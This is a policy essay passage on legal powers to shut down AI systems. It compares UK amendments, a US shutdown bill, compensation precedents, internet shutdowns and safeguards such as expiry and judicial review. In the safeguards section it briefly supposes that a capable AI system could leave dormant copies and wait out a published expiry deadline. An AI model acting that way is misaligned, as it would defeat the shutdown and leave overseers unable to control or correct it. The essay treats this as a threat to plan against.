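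Under the government's clauses in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could, in an urgent case, make the regulations that list which organisations may be given directions. These regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The time limit applies only to the list, and anything already done under the regulations would stay valid, so a direction given in the first week might outlive them.

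### Who pays for a shutdown

Two wartime cases show how uncertain compensation can be. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the government did not have to pay the owners. British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma for the same reason in 1942, and in 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the owners were entitled to compensation. Parliament passed an Act in 1965 cancelling that right, including for claims already under way.

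An AI company whose data centre a government disabled could expect a similar argument. The case for compensation is weakest if the company's own negligence caused the emergency, and strongest for the data centre's other customers, who did nothing wrong. A fund for those customers would make operators more willing to obey a doubtful order at once. It could also make a finance ministry reluctant to approve such an order, so the money should be set aside beforehand.

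### Powers that outlast their reasons

Critics of a shutdown power fear that a government will use it against people it dislikes and keep it after the danger has passed. Officials could call a chatbot unsafe because it answered questions about a corruption scandal, or withdraw one company's model just as a favoured competitor launched its own.

National emergencies in the United States tend to last. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran. His successors kept renewing it, and it was still in force 46 years later, along with more than 40 others. Most are used to impose sanctions on foreign governments or groups, often with wide support in Congress, so their age alone does not prove abuse. Still, annual renewal is a weak check when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it.

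Internet shutdowns are closer to what a government would do to an AI system. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Some governments have cut the internet during protests and elections, and Iraq and Syria have done it to stop pupils cheating in exams. Once officials can easily order a shutdown, they may use it for problems that are not emergencies.

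India cut off phones and the internet in Kashmir in August 2019, when it ended the region's autonomy. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish and review its orders. High-speed mobile internet returned only in February 2021, almost 13 months after the ruling.

An order to stop one AI model would affect far fewer people than cutting off a region. But in August a California judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the American government had used a security power unlawfully against the AI company. Foreign customers also worry about losing access to American services. Kelly cites a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents shared this concern, amid fears that the US government could cut off cloud computing. Proton has an interest in that result because it sells European alternatives.

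### The case for writing the power down

Supporters of a shutdown law reply that governments without one will improvise. Representative Ted Lieu told Anadolu Agency that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The export controls placed on Anthropic's models in June support his argument, because an order under his bill would at least have come with a report to Congress and could have been challenged in an appeals court.

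This reply assumes that a government with a carefully limited law will use it, but British ministers did not use theirs in the pandemic. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, they would have needed Parliament's approval within seven days of presenting their regulations, and the regulations would have lapsed after 30 days. Instead, on 26 March 2020, they imposed the first English lockdown under a public health law that allowed 28 days for approval, not counting long parliamentary breaks. MPs approved the rules on 4 May, 39 days after ministers made them. The proposed urgent procedure for vendor-related directions would count its 28 days in the same way.

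A new shutdown law will therefore restrain a government only if it also stops officials from using other laws that are easier to invoke. Congress could make the AI Kill Switch Act the only law under which officials may order an American company to stop running a model in the United States, which would rule out export controls and older emergency laws. The bill has no such clause, and adding one would leave officials with no other power to order a shutdown if a real emergency fell outside the bill's definitions.

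### Safeguards and the time they take

Narrow triggers can cause the longest delays, because officials have to establish that the conditions are met before they act. If the law requires proof that an AI system caused the damage, they might wait for days. Allowing them to order a short precautionary pause on reasonable suspicion would reduce the delay to about the time it takes to write the order.

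Under a proportionality rule, the minister must consider milder steps first. This may take less than an hour if the developer has already listed the available steps and what each would disrupt. Without such a list, engineers would have to work out the steps and their effects while the system was running.

Automatic expiry does not slow the response on the first day, but it could later end the powers too soon. Investigators can rarely prove that no dormant copy remains, and a capable AI system might wait for a published deadline. Officials should therefore be able to renew an order, but renewals should become harder to obtain. Under South Africa's constitution, for example, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%, and each can last no more than three months. A determined minority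 could block a justified extension under this rule, but by then officials would have had months to get an ordinary law passed.

Independent review before an order is issued could take hours or days, depending on whether a judge with the right security clearance is on call. Review afterwards does not slow the first response, but it needs a deadline, as the long wait in Kashmir shows. The American bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones has proposed an appeal to a tribunal that could reconsider the facts as well as the law. UK Parliament's text of the proposal allows appeals only against penalties and formal findings that a company broke the rules, so a company that obeyed a mistaken direction could not appeal against it.

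Writing public reports takes staff away from the response, and an attacker may learn from them what officials know. A one-page notice on the first day, giving the legal basis and the expiry date, would take little time and reveal little. The British government's clauses would require a public notice of each vendor-related direction, but ministers could leave out anything that might harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage. Ministers could also forbid the recipient to disclose that the direction exists. Such a ban may be necessary while investigators are tracing copies of a model, but it should expire too, or the people affected may never learn why their service stopped.
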